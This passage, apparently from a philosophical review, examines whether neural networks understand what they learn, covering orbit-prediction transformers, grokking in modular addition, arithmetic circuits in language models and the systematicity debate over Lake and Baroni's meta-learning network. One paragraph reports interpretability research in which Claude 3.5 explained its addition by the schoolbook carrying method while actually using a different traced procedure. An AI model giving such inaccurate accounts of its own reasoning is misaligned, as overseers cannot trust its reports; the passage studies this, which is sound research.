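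This makes it doubtful that the probe predicts how well a network will transfer. Vafa and colleagues say it does, citing correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance on the three questions and a ratio of the two probe scores (respecting divided by one minus distinguishing). But they report these correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, the correlations for accuracy are the same size but negative (about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. One untrained network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of this, so the figures don't show that good probe scores harm transfer, but they also don't support the claim that good scores predict better transfer.

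The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. Raising the number of examples per task from 10 to 500 lowered the Othello transformer's score for respecting from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its score for distinguishing from 0.36 to 0.85. The inputs came from only 210 ten-move openings. The researchers chose openings with the same moves in different orders, so that a network couldn't do well just by noticing which moves had occurred.

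### Ellipses from a long context, forces from a short one

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure of the orbit network first to its tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of the solar system into 7,000 bins, each about a seventieth of the distance from the Earth to the sun, and made every bin a separate token. Each token starts as a random list of numbers, so at first two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

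The original network had learned the map from tokens to coordinates only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to its tokens, the probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit, mapped through the tokens, became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute distances or a force that depends on them. This diagnosis assumes that the map has to be linear. The original network predicted orbits extremely accurately, so it must have had some usable information about position, and Liu and colleagues concede that it could in principle store the map non-linearly.

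The bins were too fine for the amount of data. In small experiments on a point that swings back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins makes the unexplained share about 2.5 times larger, while doubling the data cuts it by about 55%. Very wide bins would preserve the map but make the predictions imprecise.

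Using the coordinates themselves as inputs avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors, because the network feeds each prediction back in as an input and a slight mistake grows until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. They taught the network to recover from small errors by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every size of training set they tried.

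The improved network still didn't learn Newton's force. It received up to 100 past positions. Linear probes of its activations recovered the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues infer that the network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along the curve.

They then cut the context to the last two positions. The reason this can be enough is that, over a short time step Δt,

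**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms on the right continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the third bends it towards the sun. Two positions are too few to fix an ellipse directly, so a network that has only these needs the acceleration. The probes now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. At intermediate lengths, the balance shifted gradually from one to the other.

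### What the reply settles

The original failure depended on the training set-up, since changing how the network receives positions, and how many it receives, changed what probes could read from it. This undercuts any general conclusion that transformers can't learn Newtonian structure from orbits. But Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by using one planet, a sun of fixed mass and a single time step. Their evidence that the short-context network uses forces comes from linear probes, which show only that the force can be decoded. They didn't run the inductive bias probe on their own networks, so nobody knows whether either network would learn a new task about forces from a few examples.

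The experiments also don't show that the researchers' changes are necessary. In their summary of *From Kepler to Newton* for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, the researchers write that without the assumptions they built in, "it is impossible to learn". But they tested only some of the ways to train such a network, and their scaling results suggest that more data can partly replace a better choice of tokens.

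The exchange shows that accurate predictions don't establish which structure a network has learned. The long-context network, which fits ellipses as Kepler did, predicted more accurately over many steps than the one from which the force can be read out, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two on prediction alone would therefore pick the network that fits ellipses.

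Researchers also have to specify in advance the structure they are testing for. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this about their test, and it is also true of the probes in the reply. A poor score rules out, at most, the specified structure. In the orbit experiment, even the choice of coordinates may matter. For one planet and a sun of known mass, position and velocity contain the same information as the ellipse together with the planet's place and direction on it. But the invented tasks were linear functions of the Newtonian quantities, and most of these are not linear functions of an ellipse's dimensions. A network that represented orbits as ellipses could therefore do badly on these tasks and well on tasks built around ellipses.

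Another worry is that the researchers supplied part of the answer. Cutting the context to two positions builds in the assumption that a planet's present position and velocity determine its future, which is a substantial piece of physics. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, examines a similar case using Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One version of his system learns curves for the planet's position in the sky over time. Another has Kepler's geometry built in and only has to find the particular ellipse. This second version found an eccentricity, a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle, of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093.

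Freeborn says we could give most of the credit for this success to whoever built in the ellipses, or we could point out that Kepler too searched only among simple geometric curves. He is willing to credit the system with understanding if the built-in assumptions are correct. The short-context network has a somewhat stronger claim to understanding, since its designers did not build in a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

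### Would fitting ellipses be a lesser understanding?

Kepler would have failed a test for Newton's law of gravitation, but it would be strange to conclude that he didn't understand orbits. Freeborn's account allows for degrees of understanding. Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations. Kepler could derive the positions from a simple model, so he understood more. Newton derived the ellipses from a force, and Gauss explained why such a force would weaken with the square of the distance, by treating it as a field that spreads out evenly in three dimensions. Each thinker after Brahe could explain something that the previous one had to accept as a basic fact.

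On this view, a network that fits ellipses understands the shape of orbits and how planets move along them, but not why they have that shape. This seems right, provided the network uses the ellipse to make its predictions. The view also suggests that a transfer test should match the level of understanding being tested. Learning an orbit's eccentricity from a few examples would be a fair test of understanding at Kepler's level, while learning the force would test it at Newton's. Even at Newton's level, understanding needn't take the form of an equation. Freeborn argues that a physicist who catches a ball has a tacit model of its path, although the same physicist would probably miss the ball on the moon.

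The two orbit networks should behave differently when something disturbs a planet, such as a collision that suddenly changes its velocity. The short-context network needs only two positions recorded after the collision to predict the new orbit. At that point, the long-context network's input would still include up to 98 positions from the old ellipse, which could distort its predictions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would predict better in situations outside its training data, but they did not test this.

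Both networks would probably fail on other changes, such as a change in the sun's mass. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving at exactly escape speed and would never return. Newton's law predicts this because it relates the force to the sun's mass. The short-context network was trained only on a sun of one mass, so at best it had learned how the force changes with distance from that sun.

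## Modular addition: one procedure in place of memorised answers

The two orbit networks learned different procedures because researchers gave them different inputs. A network that learns modular addition changes its procedure partway through training, although its inputs stay the same. Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping only the remainder. On a clock, for example, nine hours after seven o'clock is four o'clock, so 7 + 9 = 4 modulo 12.

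In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The network soon got all the training sums right but still did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

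Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, after a science fiction word for deep understanding. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation. With modulus 12, for example, each step around the circle is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 9 becomes 270°. Their sum is 480°, a full turn plus 120°, which is the angle for 4. The network needs no separate step to find the remainder, because a full turn returns to the starting point.

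The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. If w is the angle of one step, the standard formulas for adding angles are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The coordinates are (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (0, −1) for 9. The formulas combine them into (−0.5, 0.87), the point at 120°.

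The network then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, but on a circle with 30° steps its neighbours score almost as high, at 0.87. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles with different step sizes and adds the scores. A second circle with 150° steps would help with 7 + 9 as follows.

| Possible answer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
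|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 30° steps | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Score with 150° steps | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The next-best answers, 2 and 6, now score only half as high as the top answer. The network trained on modulus 113 used five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113.

### Evidence for the procedure

A flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network, so the evidence should come from a less adjustable method. Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform, a fixed calculation that rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. With 113 numbers there are 56 possible frequencies. Only six were noticeable in the network's initial representations of the numbers, and its later parts used five. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for nearly all the weights that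 turn the neurons' activations into scores. Along these directions, the activations closely followed the cosine or sine of the combined angle, as the formulas predict.

The researchers then removed parts of the calculation and measured the network's loss, the error that training reduces. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the activations, the network did worse than guessing. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because the researchers could replace most of the neurons with their own description of what they compute.

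Their results were broadly similar for networks with more layers, other prime moduli and other amounts of training data. But different training settings can produce different circuits, according to earlier findings reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task.

Knowing the five frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues follow how the procedure developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000, it built the rotation circuit, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. That accuracy jumped only later, as the network lost the memorised answers. Someone who looked only at test scores, as Dr Benchmark would, could not have seen the circuit forming.

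The change depends on weight decay, a training rule that pushes weights towards zero. Memorisation and rotation both get the training sums right, but rotation uses smaller weights. The networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. When there was enough training data, accuracy on training and unseen sums rose together, with no delay.

### Understanding as unification and compression

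The case suggests that understanding a domain means replacing many separately stored facts with a compact principle that generates them. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that science advances understanding by using the same few patterns of reasoning to derive many phenomena, which leaves fewer facts that we must accept without explanation. Daniel Wilkenfeld later treated understanding as compression, in which a short representation replaces a large amount of information. Beckmann and Queloz draw on both accounts and argue that the rotation circuit satisfies them.

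Freeborn makes compression precise with a standard measure from information theory. A hypothesis H compresses some data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of the shortest plain listing of the data, L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified. A list of all 12,769 answers modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits. The rule "add and take the remainder" fits in one line of code and leaves nothing unspecified.

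Compression here means that a much shorter description covers what the weights do after grokking, even though the number of weights stays the same. The criterion also gives a reason to deny understanding to Block's machine, because its table of conversations, though complete, is only a list.

Freeborn points out that compression isn't enough for understanding. An image classifier may learn that cows stand on grass, which compresses its training pictures well but fails on a cow at the beach. The principle a model learns also has to capture something that stays true when irrelevant details change.

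How compact a procedure seems also depends on how we describe it. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime found that the networks used all frequencies, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the researchers' use of waves suited to addition. It reports that the pattern is sparse when described with waves suited to multiplication, and that the network converts multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents. This gives 3⁵, which equals 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. A researcher who used only the waves suited to addition would have missed this compact procedure, much as researchers missed the board when they first used linear probes on Othello-GPT.

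### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use the rotation circuit as their main example of principled understanding, the highest of their three tiers of understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and each tier connects different things. Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. It can be static, as when a model has learned that Marie Curie was a physicist, or dynamic, as when Othello-GPT updates its representation of the board after a move. Principled understanding connects facts through a rule that generates them.

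A general procedure alone does not reach the third tier. Many language models contain induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. If a text has already mentioned Michael Jordan, such a circuit helps the model predict "Jordan" after the next "Michael". It works for any name and even for random strings, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't capture how any facts are related.

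They also distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model gains in training, from the fluid understanding needed to discover a new principle while solving a problem. The rotation network has only the first kind. It cannot take a different modulus as input, so no instruction could make it add modulo 12. People who understand clocks can do that easily. This contrast suggests that a principle can be compact but very narrow.

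### How language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four of them, including Meta's Llama3-8B. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the neurons that promoted the right answer, 158. One neuron in Llama3-8B was highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others responded to simple properties of the numbers in the problem, such as whether the first was even. Many such neurons each raised the probability of 158 a little, and together they made it the most likely answer.

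The researchers call this a bag of heuristics. For each of the four basic operations, they could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to a simple rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of rules didn't cause its mistakes. The rules' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

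Nikankin and colleagues also studied saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. The heuristics built up gradually, and they were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well. The researchers found no sign of a switch like the one in grokking.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5. According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary, when the model added 36 and 59, one path gave a rough estimate of 92, while more exact paths determined that the last digit was 5 and the last two digits were 95. The estimate and the last digit would have been enough, since 95 is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

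When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one they had traced in the model. The model had plenty of opportunity to learn the explanation from text, but it had to develop its own way of adding within a few layers. A model can therefore state a compact principle correctly while using a different procedure, so its explanation is poor evidence of which procedure it follows.

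### One adder for numbers and months

More recent work suggests that the heuristics may be better organised than the word "bag" implies. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, where we might expect it to rotate from August to February.

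The researchers established this by swapping activations between questions, using the kind of linear map that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced. When they copied the relevant activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The reverse swap, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made it answer February. Sometimes the model added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month. For questions about months that it had answered incorrectly, the swap still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

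Just 28 neurons in one layer carry out most of this computation, and the model uses them for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy in ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each of which finds the remainder of the sum for a different divisor: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the remainder is 0 for the divisor 2, 2 for 5, 10 and 20, and 22 for 50 and 100. A neuron that responds to even sums is one part of a calculation on several circles, much like the rotation network's, though it would look like an isolated heuristic if we studied it alone.

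This means that a long list of simple rules is weak evidence against a shared procedure, because the rules may be parts of that procedure. It doesn't refute Nikankin and colleagues, who studied a slightly older model, four operations and many more layers.

On Kitcher's account, the shared adder would be a gain in unification, since one procedure covers four kinds of question. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports something similar in a small model, which appears to use the same circuit to add numbers and to add letters that stand for numbers. Llama-3.1-8B's unification is incomplete, however. Feucht and colleagues found that it answers most questions about weekdays, months and hours correctly but can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. Someone who saw what the three kinds of question have in common would find the explicit arithmetic no harder.

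The procedure a model learns also depends on how it receives numbers, as it did for the orbit networks. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When an answer took several tokens, the models had to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and they developed circular representations. When the answer fitted into one token, several strategies worked, and the outcome varied with the training algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read numbers one digit at a time might not use a bag of heuristics.

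### Real but fractured understanding

Freeborn offers a definition that covers both the rotation circuit and less tidy cases. A system systematically understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- That model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the target.
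- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For the rotation network, the target is addition modulo 113 and the property is the correct answer to each sum. The bridge principles assign tokens to numbers and take the highest-scoring output as the answer. Freeborn trained a similar network on 60% of the sums, and it also grokked. His test for memorisation is to change details that shouldn't matter and check whether the predictions remain correct.

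He thinks deep learning systems often meet these conditions but rarely achieve the unity that scientists look for. According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, their understanding is real but consists of many locally reliable pieces. The pieces may use variables that don't match the domain's natural ones, rely on patterns found only in the training data, or be so entangled that the system can't reuse them separately. A small change in the input can move the system from one piece to another and abruptly change its answer.

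Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks have room for patchwork solutions, training tends to find those solutions first because it proceeds by small local improvements, and once the loss is low there is little pressure to reorganise. Networks trained on modular addition did reorganise, because weight decay supplied that pressure and the task had a simple rule to learn.

He borrows a test of unity from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who asks whether evidence for one part of a theory supports the other parts. Before grokking, the network's correct answer to 55 + 71 modulo 113, which is 13, is no evidence that it will correctly answer 14 for 56 + 71. After grokking it is, because the same procedure produces both answers.

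The hypothesis fits much of what researchers have found, including the Manhattan networks' impossible streets. But it is hard to refute, because Freeborn accepts that some systems are more unified and doesn't say how many pieces make an understanding fractured. He cites the bag of heuristics as an example, but the shared adder shows that apparent fragments can fit together once researchers find the right way to describe them.

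### Does understanding have to be compact?

People who are good at arithmetic also use several methods. To add 36 and 59, someone might add 60 and subtract 1, then check that the last digit is right. We don't think they understand addition any less than someone who always carries. Freeborn makes a similar point about chess grandmasters, who rely on recognising many patterns and can't derive their moves from a few principles. A criterion for understanding that ruled out mixed methods would also rule out most human expertise.

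Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts, but they argue that people can notice when a shortcut doesn't apply, override it and look for a simpler explanation. In a language model, good and bad methods work in parallel with little central control, and a bad one can determine the output. They cite studies of models that contain a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid. Other circuits, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, can outweigh it, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about absurd things. They conclude that such a model deserves less trust than a mind that relies on a few unifying principles, even when the model usually gets the right answer.

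This is a good reason for caution, but it concerns control more than compactness. A model with one compact but mistaken principle would be worse than a model with several methods that corrected one another. Some compression seems necessary in any domain too large to list. The heuristics in Llama3-8B already provide it, since there are about half a million additions with answers up to 1,000 and only a few thousand important neurons. A single principle is necessary for understanding why all those sums come out as they do, but a person or a model can add reliably without that understanding.

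Researchers could test for control by disturbing one method and leaving the others alone. For example, they could shift Claude's rough estimate for 36 + 59 from 92 to 52. If Claude then confidently answered 55, it would only be combining the outputs of its methods. If it could write out its working, find that the results disagreed and return to 95, it would be using one method to check another.

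## Invented languages: recombining known words

Language depends on the kind of reuse found in Llama-3.1-8B's shared adder. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", which uses the same words and grammar. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this dependence between abilities systematicity and argued that neural networks couldn't explain it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone using a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought has no such gaps either, and that this can't be an accident. They explained it by arguing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. A mind that represents John's seeing Mary as *saw(John, Mary)* already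 has everything it needs to represent Mary's seeing John as *saw(Mary, John)*.

The philosopher Gareth Evans stated a similar requirement in 1982, now known as the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, if I can think that the bridge is orange and that the cabinet is old, I can think that the bridge is old. According to *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011), philosophers treat this as a necessary condition for conceptual thought but disagree about its exact formulation. For instance, it is unclear whether someone who can think that the cabinet is old and that seven is prime must be able to think that the cabinet is prime. *The generality of particular thought* rejects Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one.

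Under the constraint, a model that responds to a concept in familiar contexts understands it only if it can also combine the concept with whatever else it can represent, within some sensible range.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes a hypothetical language with just four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A program could store them as a list and handle every rearrangement correctly, but nothing about a list requires all four to be on it. If someone deleted *bRa*, the other three would work as before.

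The example separates three claims, each stronger than the last:

- The system behaves systematically. If it can handle a sentence, it can handle the rearrangements.
- It does so because of its structure. It has parts that stand for *a*, *b* and R, and it uses the same parts in each sentence.
- The structure guarantees it. No system built that way could have one ability and lack the other.

The list and Block's machine, with its vast store of conversations, satisfy only the first claim. The third is difficult to satisfy even with a symbolic program. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that a programmer can add a rule that *a* may appear only in first place, and the program can then represent *aRb* but not *bRa*. They say that symbolic systems are systematic by default, because making them unsystematic takes deliberate effort.

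Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is often presented as a dilemma. Either neural networks fail to behave systematically, or they succeed by implementing a symbolic system, in which case that system explains their success. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the first half predicts that networks will do worse than people on certain tasks. Testing the second half requires evidence from inside the network. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn meant compositionality as a property of mental representations, so systematic behaviour alone can't meet their challenge.

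### Learning from a hundred thousand small languages

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) is the best-known attempt to meet it. Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 episodes. Each episode had its own invented language, with four words for coloured discs and three words that rearrange or repeat discs. Given some study examples and a new phrase, the network had to produce the right row of discs. Because the meanings changed between episodes, the network could not rely on memorising that "dax" is red and had to work out the meanings from the examples each time. Lake and Baroni call the method meta-learning for compositionality because the network practises learning new languages.

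They then froze the weights and tested the network on a language it had not met. With one possible assignment of colours, the language works like this:

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | red, green, blue, yellow | "dax" is red |
| fep | repeat the colour before it three times | "dax fep" is red, red, red |
| blicket | put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green |
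| kiki | swap what comes before it with what comes after | "dax kiki lug" is blue, red |

The learner sees examples but no definitions, and sees "zup" only on its own. It must then interpret the phrase "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The study examples indicate that "kiki" applies last, so we first work out the phrases on either side of it. "Dax blicket zup" gives red, yellow, red. "Zup fep" gives yellow, yellow, yellow. "Kiki" swaps them, so the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red. A learner who gets this right has used "zup" in two constructions in which it never appeared during study.

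Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 study examples and 10 test phrases of this kind. The table compares the people with the network when its answers were sampled from the probabilities it assigned.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one disc for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
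| Errors with "kiki" that kept the discs in the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks because Lake and Baroni replaced some of the correct answers in training with typical human mistakes, in about the proportions they had observed in people. A network trained this way should end up with a similar score. The more important result is that the network from the most systematic training run got every phrase right when it gave its most probable answer. People did the task without any of the network's 100,000 practice episodes, although Lake and Baroni suggest that children may develop the same skill through years of learning words.

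The practice clearly helped on SCAN, a standard test in which "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. The training data contain "jump" only by itself, and the test uses it in longer commands. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, while one trained with the new method got 0.22% wrong. But the new method still failed every time on SCAN's longer action sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a similar test. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works only when new episodes resemble the training episodes.

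### Yellow discs and nine repetitions

Goodale and Mascarenhas examined a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, without the human mistakes. They kept the study examples, generated 100 new test phrases at random, and tested each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 phrases, under some assignments for 24 and under none for 25.

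One of the phrases the network got wrong is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", the example worked through above. It produced the correct row in 46% of the assignments. Another 24% of its answers fitted a different grouping of the words, in which "blicket" applies last, which the study examples do not support. Yet the network had succeeded on "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which Lake and Baroni used in their test. Goodale and Mascarenhas treat the two as nearly the same phrase, and compare the failure to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". But Lake and Baroni's phrase was an easier test than it appeared, because the correct answer is six yellow discs, and a network that put the discs in the wrong order would still pass.

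Accuracy also depended on which colour the new word stood for. On the phrase above, it was 62% when "zup" meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. Shuffling the study examples raised both figures, but yellow was still the worst colour, at 41%. Yellow is no harder than green in this language, so a learner who had grasped the rules would do equally well with either.

Finally, they changed the meaning of "fep". In training, the words that repeat discs had always produced between two and eight of them. The network could learn a "fep" that repeats a disc a few times, with accuracy declining towards eight, but not one that repeats it nine times. It also couldn't learn a "fep" that repeats a disc once, which only requires leaving the disc as it is. With either of these last two meanings, it couldn't even copy an answer that was already among the study examples. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained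 new networks without any rules of length four, the networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although they had been trained on three and five.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) reports related problems in the practice languages. If the choice of words and colours is ignored, 179 of the 200 languages set aside for checking the network used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. The network might therefore succeed on them by recognising a familiar combination and filling in the words and colours. Even so, its accuracy in the three worst languages was only 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst one, it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", which made "twice" harder to learn, but the other examples settled what "thrice" meant.

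Lake and Baroni had said that the method wouldn't extend to languages unlike those in training, and the trouble with nine repetitions confirms this. Sums in base 9 showed a similar limit in GPT-4. The dependence on yellow and the 25 phrases that always failed are more damaging because they involve familiar rules, familiar colours and phrases of ordinary length, so they contradict the claim that the network is systematic within its own range.

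### Are people any more systematic?

People got almost a fifth of the phrases wrong too. Lake and Baroni argue that human beings are "not purely algebraic machines", and that a good model of the mind should share our habits as well as our successes. In another experiment, they showed 29 people seven phrases without examples and asked for plausible meanings. Seventeen people gave one disc per word, in order, with a different answer for each phrase. A network trained on such responses did the same in 65% of its samples. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained on many small tasks could handle new combinations of colours and animals and, like people, did better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed.

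Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn never asked for an imitation of human behaviour. Someone who has had a bad experience with a man called Bill may stumble over a sentence about him, but we don't conclude that they can't understand it. This distinction between competence and performance doesn't help the network much here, because the version that failed was the one trained without human errors, which was supposed to represent competence.

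Millière and Buckner attribute the disagreement to whether models are compared with an idealised symbolic system or with real people, whose performance is uneven. The second standard allows a direct comparison, but that comparison is incomplete because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new phrases. They accept that people might, in principle, fail on the same phrases, but they doubt it. They have good reason to, since it would be very surprising if adults who had learned to repeat a disc three times and five times couldn't repeat it four times.

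### Four tests for a concept

All of this concerns behaviour. To find out whether a network reuses the same internal parts, researchers have to look inside. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, made an early attempt, based on conditions that Fodor set out in a later book on concepts. They used pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes. Each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge, such as ovals in a horizontal row with clean edges. Five image networks had to pass four tests:

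- **Grounding:** the network's labels should depend on the visible properties that define the class. Accuracy was about 98%.
- **Type:** a probe that learns to detect "vertical" in some classes should also detect it in classes it hasn't seen. The probes did well, and better when they had learned from more classes.
- **Modularity:** removing one property from the activations should leave the others readable. The networks largely passed.
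- **Causation:** removing a property should stop the network from telling apart classes that differ only in that property, and leave its other distinctions intact. Every network failed.

A probe could find "oval" in the activations, and could still find "vertical" after "oval" was removed, but the part used for labelling the pictures continued to distinguish ovals from rectangles. Lovering and Pavlick consider one explanation, that the networks represent "oval" and "horizontal" separately but also store "horizontal ovals" as a single unit, like an entry in a phrase book, and that the labels depend on this unit.

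The other explanation is that the removal didn't work. Lovering and Pavlick erased only the most noticeable direction for each property, and when they erased more, accuracy fell for every property. Hao and Linzen needed eight directions to control grammatical number in BERT. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that their test assesses the network and the removal method together, so a better method might reverse the result.

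The tests also leave out the kind of combination that matters most for systematicity, in which swapping the roles of the words changes the meaning. "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John" describe different events, whereas a picture of horizontal ovals is the same as one of ovals arranged horizontally.

### Keeping track of who did what

Suppose a network represented a sentence by adding up a list of numbers for each word. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), they sum to (4, 3) in either order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. To distinguish them, the network needs to connect each word with its position, which is an example of what cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

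Millière and Buckner describe several mechanisms that transformers use to solve the binding problem. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that language models add a kind of matching tag to the activations for a thing and for its attribute, which shows that the two belong together. In a text about Ann in Rome and Bob in Oslo, such tags would link Ann to Rome and Bob to Oslo. Other researchers trained transformers on artificial tasks and found circuits that use activation space like a computer's memory, storing each variable's value where later steps can look it up.

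McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August, propose a general description of how networks encode structure. It uses tensor product representations, which one of the researchers, Paul Smolensky, introduced in the late 1980s as a way for networks to represent symbols. Each word is a filler, each position is a role, and both have their own lists of numbers. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. Adding the grids for all the pairs gives the whole sentence:

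**E** = W(**f₁** ⊗ **r₁** + **f₂** ⊗ **r₂** + …) + **b**

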